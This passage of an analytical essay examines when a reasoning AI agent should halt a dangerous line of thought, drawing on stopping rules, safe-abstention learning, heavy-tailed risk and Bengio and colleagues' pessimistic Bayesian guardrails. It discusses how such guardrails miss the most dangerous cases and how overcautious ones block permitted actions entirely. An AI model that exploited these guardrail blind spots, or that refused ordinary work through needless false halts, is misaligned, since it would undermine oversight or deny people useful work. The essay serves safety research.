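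*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from decision more fully. At each pause in the reasoning, its system predicts whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will appear at any later point, and whether the final answer will match the current one. A simple rule then uses these predictions and a penalty for generating more text to decide whether to stop. The system cut one model's text by 41% and another's by 51% without loss of accuracy, and the last two predictions each improved its decisions. When the penalty changes, only the rule needs refitting.

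An agent facing hazards could use the same design, with one part predicting where a line of thought will lead and another weighing the harm, but it would be hard to train. Ni and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning on thousands of problems, up to eight times each, and then graded the answers it would have given at many points along the way. To teach an agent about danger this way, its trainers would have to let it finish dangerous lines of thought. If one line of thought in a million were catastrophic, the roughly 31,000 that this procedure can produce for one of the models Ni and colleagues used would almost certainly include none.

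Telling a model what its thoughts are worth may not be enough. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with a shared limit on reasoning. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of reasoning towards the end. In the longest exams, the effort a model spent on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with the question's position and only 0.11 with its points. A prompt to plan made the models spread their effort more evenly, but did not direct it to the questions worth most. The paper did not test penalties for dangerous thoughts, but a model that mostly ignores points might also ignore a stated hazard.

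A separate controller, like the one in *Thinking Before Thinking*, can help. It first lists possible next steps without access to the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out too early an option that is valuable but uses a lot of the budget. It then weighs the options against the budget. On a test of reconstructing programs, it scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, against 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. But with small budgets, the controller's own thinking could use up more than it saved.

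### Adding the hazard

Suppose each step of thought also carries a hazard, which the agent subtracts along with the penalty for thinking. Hay and colleagues' reasoning still works if the agent counts all the expected harm from a step when it takes that step, and can then stop without further harm. In that case, if taking one more step and stopping is worthwhile, an optimal agent could do the same, so the myopic policy still errs only by stopping too soon.

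For example, suppose each simulation in the one-city problem has a penalty of 0.02 and a hazard of 0.03. The plan to run up to two simulations is still worth about 0.04, but the myopic manager halts at once, which is a false halt.

A large hazard makes the myopic policy more accurate because it acts like a large penalty on thinking. When Callaway and colleagues raised the penalty for gathering evidence in their prediction task from 0.001 to 0.1, the true value of gathering another piece became the myopic value minus the penalty. If thoughts are so dangerous that at most one is worth having, an agent loses nothing by looking only one thought ahead.

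Looking further ahead does not protect an agent whose hazard estimate is wrong. If it estimates the hazard at a tenth of its true value, it may keep thinking when it should stop.

Another step of thought can do harm even when it poses no danger to the outside world, because it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, examined 379 points at which a small reasoning model held a correct answer. Continuing from those points reduced its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. A designer who tested the model on a handful of other problems could easily conclude that extra thinking was harmless. The harm in this case is small as well as rare, since a perfect stopping rule would have raised the model's overall accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

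Hammar and colleagues' programs were safe from this kind of harm because the system always kept the best version so far. But keeping an earlier draft doesn't protect an agent from a dangerous thought, because the agent still knows what it has worked out.

### Past the point of stopping

The guarantee fails if a step of thought takes away the agent's ability to stop. Suppose an agent studies a cipher to repair it. It can take three steps, in order: review known attacks, find a flaw, and turn the flaw into a working attack. Each step is worth 1 to the cipher's users after subtracting the effort of thinking, but the third also has a hazard of 5. If the agent can stop at any time, the myopic policy correctly takes the first two steps and declines the third, finishing with 2.

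Now suppose that anyone who sees the flaw immediately sees the attack, so step 3 automatically follows step 2. The myopic agent still values step 2 at 1 because it assumes it can stop there, so it takes all three steps and finishes with 3 − 5 = −2. The optimal policy would stop after step 1 and keep 1.

Delayed harm leads to the same mistake. Suppose the agent can stop after finding the flaw, but a thief copies its notes a month later and builds the attack from them. Step 2 now carries the hazard of 5. If the agent counts harm only when it happens, every step looks safe, so it again takes all three and finishes with −2. Stopping after step 2 would not have helped, because the notes already existed.

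The agent can correct this error by counting all the harm each step causes, including the harm from later steps that it won't be able to avoid. Step 2 is then worth 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, and even an agent that looks only one step ahead will refuse it. This works only if the agent recognises a point of no return before reaching it. If the probability that step 3 follows automatically is *q*, step 2 is worth 1 − 4*q*, and the agent should take it only if *q* is below one quarter. If the hazard of step 3 were 5,000 instead of 5, *q* would have to be below about one in 5,000, and few agents could estimate their own future self-control that precisely.

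An agent could lose the ability to stop in other ways. The "forbidden thoughts" that Lucassen describes might change its values so that it no longer wanted to halt. Thinking can also use up the time needed to act. If evacuating a city takes ten hours, a manager who starts a 16-hour simulation with 24 hours left will have only eight hours when it finishes, too few to evacuate, even though the simulation itself harms nobody.

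In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2015) tested agents in a world where thinking was risky in this way. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and whenever it paused to think, the wind moved it. In one version, the wind over most of the grid blew away from the goal. A policy close to the best was to think for one to three steps at the start and then move. Lin's agent, which looked one step of thought ahead, did well in many runs but occasionally thought longer and got stuck.

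Lin attributes the extra thinking to randomness in the agent's estimates of what thinking was worth. Looking only one step ahead was probably not the main cause, since the agent's calculation allowed for where the wind would take it next. The agent also had to think whenever it reached an unfamiliar place, because it had no record there to base an estimate on. While it thought, the wind carried it to other unfamiliar places, where it had to think again. When Lin added winds that could carry it back to the goal, the same agent did much better.

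Lin tried looking further ahead and reports that it led to "large accumulations of errors" and poor performance, because each prediction about a later step relied on an approximate prediction about the one before. Lin gives no figures, and a better predictor might do better. Still, an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss a point of no return, and if it looks many steps ahead, its estimates may be mostly error because errors can multiply along the chain. It seems sensible to make long forecasts only for the few steps that might be hard to undo and use the one-step rule for the rest.

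### Small risks that add up

Risks just under a fixed limit add up over the steps of one line of thought, as they do over many separate lines. Suppose a guardrail allows any step whose chance of causing harm, given no harm so far, is at most 1%. After 100 steps at that limit, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about one in 10,000 per step. To set that limit, the designer would need to know roughly how many steps the agent would take.

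A 63% total chance of harm can still be worth accepting. A programming agent might have a 1% chance at each step of damaging a file that takes 10 units of work to restore, so its hazard is 0.1 per step. If each step is worth 0.3, the agent gains 30 units over 100 steps and loses 10 on average, so it should carry on. If the harm were 1,000, the hazard would be 10 per step and even the first step would be a mistake. The guardrail gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that compares benefit with hazard at every step makes the right choice in both, and it needs no separate limit on the total chance of harm.

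That comparison is harder when the benefit comes only at the end. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and is worth *V*, each step has a 1% chance of a harm *L*, and the harm would also end the project. At the start, the agent has about a 37% chance of finishing, so the project is worthwhile only if *V* is more than about 1.7 times *L*. A myopic agent would never start, however large *V* was, because it would count the first step's risk of harm but not the benefit of finishing the proof.

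After 90 steps without harm, the remaining risk is under 10%, and continuing is worthwhile if *V* is more than about 0.11 times *L*. If *V* equals *L*, the agent should not have started but should now finish. Finishing isn't an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, because the earlier risks have passed. But an agent can't safely begin such a project planning to reconsider later, because each step without harm strengthens the case for continuing.

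## A learner that may abstain: losses without a lower limit

An agent with a good hazard estimate can weigh it against the benefit of continuing. If it has no such estimate, it has to learn, usually by trying the thing that might be dangerous. Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that later gains can make up for any early mistake. Liaw and Plaut (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*. They ask how well a learner can do when a single mistake could cause a loss of any size, but the learner can always decline to act.

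Liaw and Plaut's model runs for *T* rounds. In each round the learner receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits, which means carrying out a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut had self-driving cars and surgical robots in mind, but the model also fits an agent that can halt its own reasoning. Halting is then abstaining, continuing is committing, and the reward is the benefit minus the harm.

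Each input is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. At the origin, committing is worthwhile. The reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance, so if *L* is 1, the reward for committing at distance 50 is between −50 and 1. The learner sees this reward, with random noise added, only if it commits.

The learner's regret is the total amount by which it falls short of always making the right choice. Liaw and Plaut count a method as successful if its expected regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

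No method could succeed without some assumption about which actions are safe. If one of two unfamiliar actions might bring unlimited gains and the other unlimited losses, the learner can only guess which to take. Other researchers let the learner ask a mentor for help, but Liaw and Plaut's learner has only its safe option and its knowledge that familiar inputs are fine.

### Two limits on learning

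The paper's Theorem 4.1 concerns learners that commit without considering how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose the chance that an input lies beyond distance *r* is 1/*r*, for any *r* above 1. Half of all inputs are then within distance 2, but each further doubling of the distance adds about 0.69 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − *L* × distance, a learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

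Any loss the learner suffers will be finite, and when *L* is 1, it will lose no more than 1 unit half the time. But on average, no number of good rounds can make up for the first one. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing does not help, and neither does committing with some fixed probability. Standard methods for bandit problems begin by trying every option at least once, so the theorem applies to them.

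Theorem 4.2 shows that caution doesn't always help either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every input is at distance 1,000. Either every commitment earns 1, or (with *L* at 1) every commitment loses 999. If the two cases are equally likely, a single commitment has an expected loss of about 500, and a learner that never commits misses out on 500 on average. With a million rounds at distance one million, both figures rise to about 500,000, so regret per round stays near one half however many rounds there are.

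Liaw and Plaut say the best strategy here is always to abstain. That is right if *L* is well above 1. If *L* is 0.1, however, a commitment loses only 99 in the bad case, and the learner does better to try once and find out. Its expected regret is then about 50, much less than 500, but it still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Experimenting where the losses are affordable

Liaw and Plaut's method always abstains outside a trusted region around the origin, with radius ln *T*, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. Since committing is worthwhile at the origin and the reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, no commitment inside the region can lose much more than *L* × ln *T*. With 500,000 rounds and *L* = 1, that is about 13 units, a small loss when spread over the other rounds.

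The method divides the region into small bins, roughly 2,100 of them for 500,000 rounds in one dimension. For each bin it tracks the average reward so far and a margin of error that shrinks with experience. It commits on every input in a bin until the average, plus the margin, plus an allowance for variation within the bin, is below zero. After that it permanently stops committing in that bin. The learner commits under uncertainty only inside the region.

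The learner can lose many times before it stops committing in a bin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the method typically needs about 110 commitments to stop when a bin loses 1 unit each time, but only about two when it loses 10. These figures use the standard value for a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. Small harms take longer to detect because they are hard to tell from noise, but the learner can withstand more of them.

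The paper proves the following limit on expected regret, where σ² measures the noise and O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of" when *T* is large:

O( (*L* + σ²) × *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × P(distance ≥ ln *T*) )

The term before the plus sign covers experiments inside the region, and the term after it covers harmless inputs that the learner declines because they are outside the region, forgoing at most 1 on each. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share beyond ln *T* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so regret per round does too, even with inputs like those in Theorem 4.1.

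The average regret may shrink very slowly. The power of *T* in the limit on total regret is 2/3 in one dimension and 11/12 in ten. With the other constants set to 1, even the one-dimensional limit stays above *T* until there are about 25 million rounds. A learner that always abstained would never have regret above *T*, so the theorem is useful only over a very long run.

The second part is large when the inputs follow a power law. If the share of inputs beyond distance *r* is *r*^(−α), the learner may forgo about *T*/(ln *T*)^α opportunities. With α at 1 and a million rounds, this is about 72,000, or 7%. Going from a million rounds to a trillion only halves the percentage. If the share beyond *r* were *e*^(−*r*) instead, the learner would forgo about one opportunity on average over the million rounds. A designer who knows that the inputs follow a power law can improve the bound by making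 the region larger, but each experiment could then lose more.

Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds with inputs on a line. The inputs followed either a bell curve or a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed and has an infinite average distance. Committing earned either 1 every time or 1 minus the distance. A standard method that ignored distance did well in three of the four combinations and disastrously in the fourth, which paired Cauchy inputs with rewards that fell with distance. The cautious method did well in all four. But when committing always earned 1, it would still have turned down nearly 5% of the Cauchy inputs because they lay outside its region, and it could never have discovered that they were harmless.

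### When the assumptions fail

A reasoning agent would find the smoothness assumption hardest to satisfy. It needs a measure of similarity on which similar lines of thought carry similar hazards, and it must apply that measure before thinking the thought. Yet in the cipher example, finding a flaw could be one small step away from a working attack. The method also has to be given *L*, and if the true value is ten times the value supplied, the worst loss inside the trusted region is ten times as large too.

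The theorem also requires the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. Successive thoughts usually aren't, since each leads to the next, and a line of thought can become steadily less familiar. Liaw and Plaut leave dependent inputs for future work.

Abstaining must also be safe. A robot that stops halfway through an operation may injure the patient, and an emergency manager who stops thinking still has to decide whether to evacuate. The reward for abstaining in such cases isn't 0 and may be uncertain.

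Finally, the learner in this model can in principle recover from any loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss becomes tolerable if *T* is large enough. Planning for more rounds would not make human extinction tolerable. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling such catastrophes as traps, which are states that the learner can enter but never leave.

### The cat and the cold stove

A learner that abstains doesn't find out whether the danger was real, so it may never discover its false halts. It therefore tends to correct its underestimates of danger but not its overestimates. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to a cat that, after burning itself on a hot stove, avoids cold ones too (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

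Suppose a certain kind of thought gains 5 half the time and loses 3 half the time, so it is worth 1 on average. A thousand agents try it, and each stops permanently once its own average falls below zero. About 500 lose 3 on the first attempt and stop, with an estimate of −3. Some of the others stop after later losses, and the rest continue and learn the true value. The average estimate across all the agents ends up below −1, even though each agent correctly averaged the results it saw.

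Denrell and March offered this as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. The apparent aversion may come from what they learned from experience cut short by their own choices, rather than from a dislike of risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to learners that don't give an option up completely but choose it less often when they think it inferior.

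When catastrophes are rare, an agent's early experience will usually include none, so the agent is more likely to start by underestimating the danger than by overestimating it. The hot stove effect begins after a bad experience or a false alarm. An agent can therefore be too cautious about milder harms it has experienced while still underestimating catastrophes it has never experienced.

Inside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's method nearly eliminates the hot stove effect. It gives up on a bin only after strong evidence, so the chance that it ever wrongly gives up on one is at most 1/*T*. It can wait for this evidence because the region limits each loss. Outside the region, it remains permanently cautious. An agent could similarly reduce its false halts by occasionally continuing a line of thought that it would normally halt, as long as the worst possible result was tolerable.

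### Correcting a noisy hazard estimate

An agent can also correct its estimates without experiments if it knows how hazards usually vary and how far off its readings tend to be. Suppose hazards follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 1 and the typical spread is a factor of 10, so about two-thirds of hazards fall between 0.1 and 10. Each of the agent's readings also has a lognormal error, typically a factor of 10 in either direction.

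Say the reading is 100. The prior (what the agent believed beforehand) and the reading are equally reliable, so on a logarithmic scale the best guess lies halfway between 1 and 100. The median is then 10. The remaining uncertainty is a factor of about 5 either way, and the high possibilities add more to the mean than the low ones subtract, which raises the mean to 3.76 times the median. The corrected hazard is about 38. By the same steps, a reading of 0.01 gives a median of 0.1 and a mean of about 0.38. In general:

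corrected hazard = 3.76 × √reading

The correction therefore lowers high readings and raises low ones. It leaves unchanged a reading of about 14, which is also the mean hazard before any reading. If a thought is worth 50, the agent would halt at a raw reading of 100 but continues when the reading is corrected to 38. For a thought worth only 0.1, it would continue at a raw reading of 0.01 but halts at the corrected 0.38.

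The agent also shouldn't add a margin to an estimate just because it is uncertain. It needs the mean given everything it knows, which already includes the extra weight of the high possibilities, so a further margin would count them twice. If the agent left out the prior and treated a reading of 100 as the median of its beliefs, uncertain by a factor of 10, it would get a mean of about 1,400, nearly 40 times too high. More accurate readings require less correction. If the typical error were a factor of 2, a reading of 100 would imply a mean of about 85.

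If the agent fits its prior only to the lines of thought it has completed, it will underestimate hazards in general, because it halted the lines that looked most dangerous.

A power-law prior changes the correction. Suppose the chance that a hazard exceeds *h* is 1/*h*, for any *h* above 1, and the readings are as rough as before. The corrected means are:

| Reading | Lognormal prior | Power-law prior |
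|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 18 |
| 1 million | 3,800 | 71,000 |
| 100 million | 38,000 | 7.1 million |

With a lognormal prior, very large hazards are so rare that an enormous reading is mostly error, and the larger the reading, the larger the share of it the agent should discount. With a power law under which a hazard ten times larger is only ten times rarer, at every size, the agent should divide every large reading by the same number, here about 14. If the chance that the hazard exceeds *h* falls only as 1/√*h*, the agent should not discount large readings at all.

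Both of these power laws have an infinite mean. A power law has a finite mean only if the chance of exceeding *h* eventually falls faster than 1/*h* (Pindyck 2010, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*). A reading with lognormal error makes the mean finite, as in the table. But the mean is infinite again if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the reading is meaningless, say because the part of the agent that produced it was broken. In that case only the prior is left, and its infinite mean remains infinite when multiplied by one in a million.

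### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued at length about what to do when the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can happen even if the underlying risk looks well behaved.

Suppose future changes in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follow a bell curve with a known mean but an unknown spread. Economists estimate the spread from past observations, but the true spread could be much larger than their estimate, however many observations they have. Averaging over all possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution, whose tails follow a power law. So uncertainty about a risk can produce heavy tails even if the risk itself has thin ones.

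Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of a collapse on the logarithmic scale might make it 2,000 times less likely, but it squares the value of an extra unit of consumption. The squaring eventually outweighs the fall in probability however steep the power law is, so more data doesn't solve the problem, even though it makes the tail steeper. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society should apparently give up nearly everything it has to secure a little more in the worst outcomes. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

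An agent that reasoned in this way about its own thoughts would be as paralysed as one that must never risk simulating a person. Weitzman asked whether such a principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. Remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, may also have heavy tails. Halting a thought may have one too, if the thought could have prevented a pandemic. If the expected losses from continuing and from halting are both infinite, the agent cannot use them to choose between the two.

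Liaw and Plaut's learner avoids this paralysis because abstaining is worth exactly 0 and losses near the origin are limited. For that learner, an infinite expected loss rules out only committing regardless of the input.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Critics of the dismal theorem mostly attack its assumption that losses have no limit. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but argues that the theorem's conditions are too special to cover many uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would pay that, so the loss of everything must have a finite value, just as people put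 a finite value on the loss of one life when they decide how much to spend on safety.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem needs a tail that is heavy relative to how steeply people's aversion to loss rises. To test whether real disasters have such a tail, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent of the tail was 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not heavy enough, because with an exponent of 3, for example, the theorem would need a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4, which is above the usual range.

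This seems to be off by one. Nordhaus derives the condition for the exponent of the probability density but estimates the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is larger by 1. The required risk aversion is then 3, not 4. The full sample still supports Nordhaus, since it would require 4.2, which is above the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives. The worst disasters would require only 2.4, well within that range, but that estimate is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

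Nordhaus also points out that a catastrophe should affect a decision only if the decision can change it. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend on deflection, however bad an impact would be. Similarly, an agent should not count harm from encryption research that would have happened anyway.

Pindyck shows that when losses have a limit, a thin tail can justify more caution than a heavy one. The paper compares two distributions for global warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The heavy-tailed one has a 1.7% chance of exceeding 20°C, and the thin-tailed one less than 0.005%. Without a limit, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times its value today under the thin tail and infinite under the heavy tail. If that value stops rising at 6°C, Pindyck's formulas give about 11 times for the thin tail and 9 for the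 heavy one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. If it stops rising at 15°C, they give 13 for the thin tail and 17 for the heavy one.

Even when the sum worth paying to avert each danger is finite, the total may be unaffordable if there are many dangers. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Spending that much on all twelve would take 120% of national income, which is impossible. Similarly, an agent that assessed each kind of hazard separately could give up more than the total value of its thinking.

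Weitzman had anticipated the reply that losses are finite. Limiting them removes the infinity, but the answer may then depend on the limit, and nobody knows where to set it. One of Weitzman's examples is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If people value avoiding it at 1,000 times a year's consumption (scaled by the probability), they should give up 83% of their consumption to prevent it. By the same formula, the share is 33% if the multiple is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) added that Nordhaus's climate model used the kind of utility function that Nordhaus was now criticising, so its recommendations also rested on an uncertain choice.

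How much the limit matters depends on how quickly the chance of larger hazards falls. If the chance that a hazard exceeds *h* is 1/*h*, and no hazard can be larger than a million, the mean is about 15. Raising the limit to a trillion raises the mean only to about 29, so an agent weighing that hazard against a benefit of 100 could continue under either limit. If the chance falls as 1/√*h*, the same change raises the mean from about 2,000 to 2 million. An agent weighing that hazard against a benefit of 50,000 would have to decide which limit to believe, because it could continue only under the lower one.

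## The exploding bandit: pessimistic estimates of harm

An agent with several credible accounts of a danger could average over them or act on the worst. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what an agent can guarantee by acting on the worst. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. The committee's average estimate of harm will be too low if that member belongs to an alarmed minority, but the true probability of harm can't be higher than the most alarmed member's estimate.

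A large committee will probably include somebody who is alarmed about everything, so the agent also has to consider how plausible each theory is. It does this with Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and its posterior probability is proportional to that prior multiplied by the probability the theory gave to the data. Suppose an agent has three theories about a line of thought:

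| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average is about 1.4%, while the most pessimistic theory gives 90%. Whether the agent should act on theory C depends on how plausible a theory must be to count.

### Two guarantees

In the rule behind the paper's Proposition 3.3, the agent picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Here that is C, at 0.009, so the estimate is 90%. Call the chosen theory τ̃ and the true one τ\*. The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that τ\* has a prior above zero. Then, after enough observations:

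P(harm | *x*, τ\*, data) ≤ P(harm | *x*, τ̃, data)

where *x* is the action under consideration, together with its circumstances. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior of all. The chosen theory has at least as large a product and no larger a posterior, so it must give at least as high a probability of harm.

The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an agent can't easily tell when it has made them. Once it has made many more than enough, averaging works nearly as well. The average is never lower than the true probability of harm multiplied by the true theory's posterior, so when that posterior reaches 95%, the average is at least 95% of the true probability.

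Proposition 4.5 does not assume that observations are independent, so it suits an agent whose choices affect what it sees next. It uses a cutoff, α, between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its theories from most to least plausible, and a theory counts if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, the estimate is 0.1% when α is above about 9%. Lowering α to about 9% makes B count, which raises the estimate to 5%, and lowering it to 1% makes C count, which raises the estimate to 90%.

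To use the proposition, a designer chooses an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and sets α below δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action:

P(harm | *x*, τ\*, data) ≤ the highest P(harm | *x*, τ, data) among the theories τ that count

The proof depends on a limit to how badly evidence can mislead. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying by 20, a buyer could expect to profit by holding the share until it did, so the price would rise on average after all. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its prior, and a low enough α keeps that theory in the set.

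Since δ covers the whole run, the chance of losing the true theory does not grow with the number of steps, although the risks that the agent knowingly accepts still add up.

This kind of pessimism has a clear advantage when catastrophes are rare. Suppose one theory predicts a catastrophe in every 10,000 thoughts and another predicts none. A thousand harmless thoughts reduce the odds on the first theory by only about 10%, so if the pessimistic agent was considering that theory before, it still is. An agent that estimated danger only from its own losses would have seen no sign of danger in those thousand thoughts.

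The drawback is that α may have to be very low. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. Every other theory plausible enough to pass that cutoff then counts too, including any that wrongly predict disaster.

### If the true theory is missing

Both guarantees require the agent to give the true theory a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with an agent that believes a coin is biased one way or the other when it is fair. The agent's posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other.

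Suppose that heads causes harm and has a true probability of 50%, but the agent's two theories put it at 90% and 10%. After three more tails than heads, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the 10% theory. The first rule then puts the probability of harm at 10%, and so does the second unless α is below about one in 730.

No real agent will have an exactly correct theory among those it considers. The paper notes that, when observations are independent, the theories that predict them best overall can take the place of a correct one. But a theory could predict ordinary observations extremely well and still be wrong about a catastrophe that has never occurred.

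### Ten arms and a threshold

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which an agent could play for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten features, each on or off, that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has switched on. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates after every pull. It prefers arms with higher expected rewards but doesn't always choose the best one.

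If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is just over 4, the average reward that the best arm would have on a typical machine. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 4 therefore sets off an explosion nearly half the time, while pulling one with an average of 2 does so only about 2% of the time. This means the arms most attractive to the agent are also the most likely to end the episode. Bengio and colleagues wanted to imitate situations in which something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

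The experiment compared four guardrails. Each blocked any arm whose estimated chance of exploding was above a limit *C*. Two used the rules from the propositions, one used the average over the posterior, and one was given the hidden list. If a guardrail blocked every arm, the episode ended.

Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, a low α led to few deaths and little reward, because the guardrail blocked almost everything. The rule from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious, though its assumptions did not hold here. A high α led to frequent deaths. Raising α also increased reward up to a point, but with *C* at 10% the highest values began to reduce it, because so many episodes ended early. With a moderate α, the guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better or worse.

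A low α blocks so much because it makes the guardrail consider more lists. If α is below 1/1,024, the guardrail considers every list before the first pull, including the one on which all ten features pay. On that list, an arm with three features switched on has about a 13% chance of exploding. With *C* at 10%, the guardrail therefore blocks every arm with three or more features on. In about 57% of episodes, that rules out all ten arms, so the agent never pulls one.

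A high α fails in the opposite way. While all the lists are tied, the guardrail uses only 1/α of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. With α at 0.1, it uses ten of the 1,024 lists, and if none of those ten predicts harm from a dangerous arm, the guardrail lets the agent pull it.

The theorem guarantees nothing in this experiment unless α is below 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires α below about 1/20,000. A designer who raises α until the agent earns a decent reward will probably lose the guarantee. Without it, the method is a rule of thumb that performs about as well as averaging, which is simpler to compute.

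Although the cheating guardrail used the true risks, it still allowed many deaths when *C* was 10%, because an agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would die 93% of the time. Deaths were rare only when *C* was low.

The results don't show which α is best, because Bengio and colleagues count no harm from a death beyond the lost reward. An explosion and blocking every arm both end the episode, and the agent loses the same later rewards either way. If a death counted as a loss of a million ordinary rewards, the most cautious guardrail would clearly be the best choice.

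### Too high on average, too low where it matters

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had an agent pull arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions, and compared the estimates from Proposition 4.5's rule with the true probabilities. For larger values of α, the estimates exceeded the true probabilities much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of the overestimates were for safer arms, and for arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%, the estimates with a high α were usually too low.

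An estimator can easily overestimate the danger of most lines of thought and still underestimate the danger of the worst ones. Suppose that 95 lines of thought in 100 have a 0.1% chance of doing harm and the other five have a 50% chance. An estimator that can't distinguish them gives each one the average, about 2.6%. This estimator is perfectly calibrated and overestimates the danger 95% of the time, but a guardrail with a limit of 5% would let every dangerous line through.

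When most lines of thought are harmless, a high rate of overestimating harm is not evidence of safety. A designer needs to know how often the estimate is too low for the dangerous ones, which is hard to measure when there are few of them. Bengio and colleagues could identify the dangerous arms in the bandit because they knew the hidden list.

The agent and the guardrail also share one posterior, so they are wrong about the same arms. This does less damage in the bandit than one might expect, because an arm whose reward the posterior underestimates looks less attractive as well as safer, and the agent is less likely to pull it. If the posterior overestimates the reward, the arm looks attractive but dangerous, and the usual result is a false halt.

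This partial protection exists only because harm rises with reward. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that nobody uses a certain cipher any more. Looking for flaws in it then seems to be harmless practice, and a guardrail with the same false belief would not object. (How often language models share such errors is a question that researchers have measured directly, in a later case.)

### From arms to thoughts

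The propositions would still hold if *x* were "continue this line of thought" instead of "pull this arm". The agent would need theories that predict how likely a line of thought is to do harm, and it would halt when any plausible theory gave too high a probability.

Pessimistic estimates would be harder to apply to dangerous thought than to the bandit. The bandit's agent sees a reward after every pull and knows exactly what counts as an explosion, but the harm from a thought may appear months later or never come to the agent's attention. Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of producing data about harm to future work. The agent must also search for the most alarming plausible theory each time it wants to continue, and that search could itself be dangerous, just as a test for detecting persons could create one.

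The harm in the bandit is also limited, since an explosion ends only one episode and the next starts over. If harms varied in size, an agent could use the highest expected harm among the plausible theories instead of the highest probability of harm. But this expected harm could be infinite if losses have no limit, as in the dismal theorem.

Pessimism also conflicts with the advice to keep estimates separate from costs. In the example with three theories, if the benefit of continuing is 1 and the harm is 50, the average estimate of 1.4% gives a hazard of 0.72, so the agent should continue. Theory C's estimate of 90% gives a hazard of 45, so the agent should halt. But theory C already accounts for more than half of the average, so halting is a mistake if the posteriors are right.

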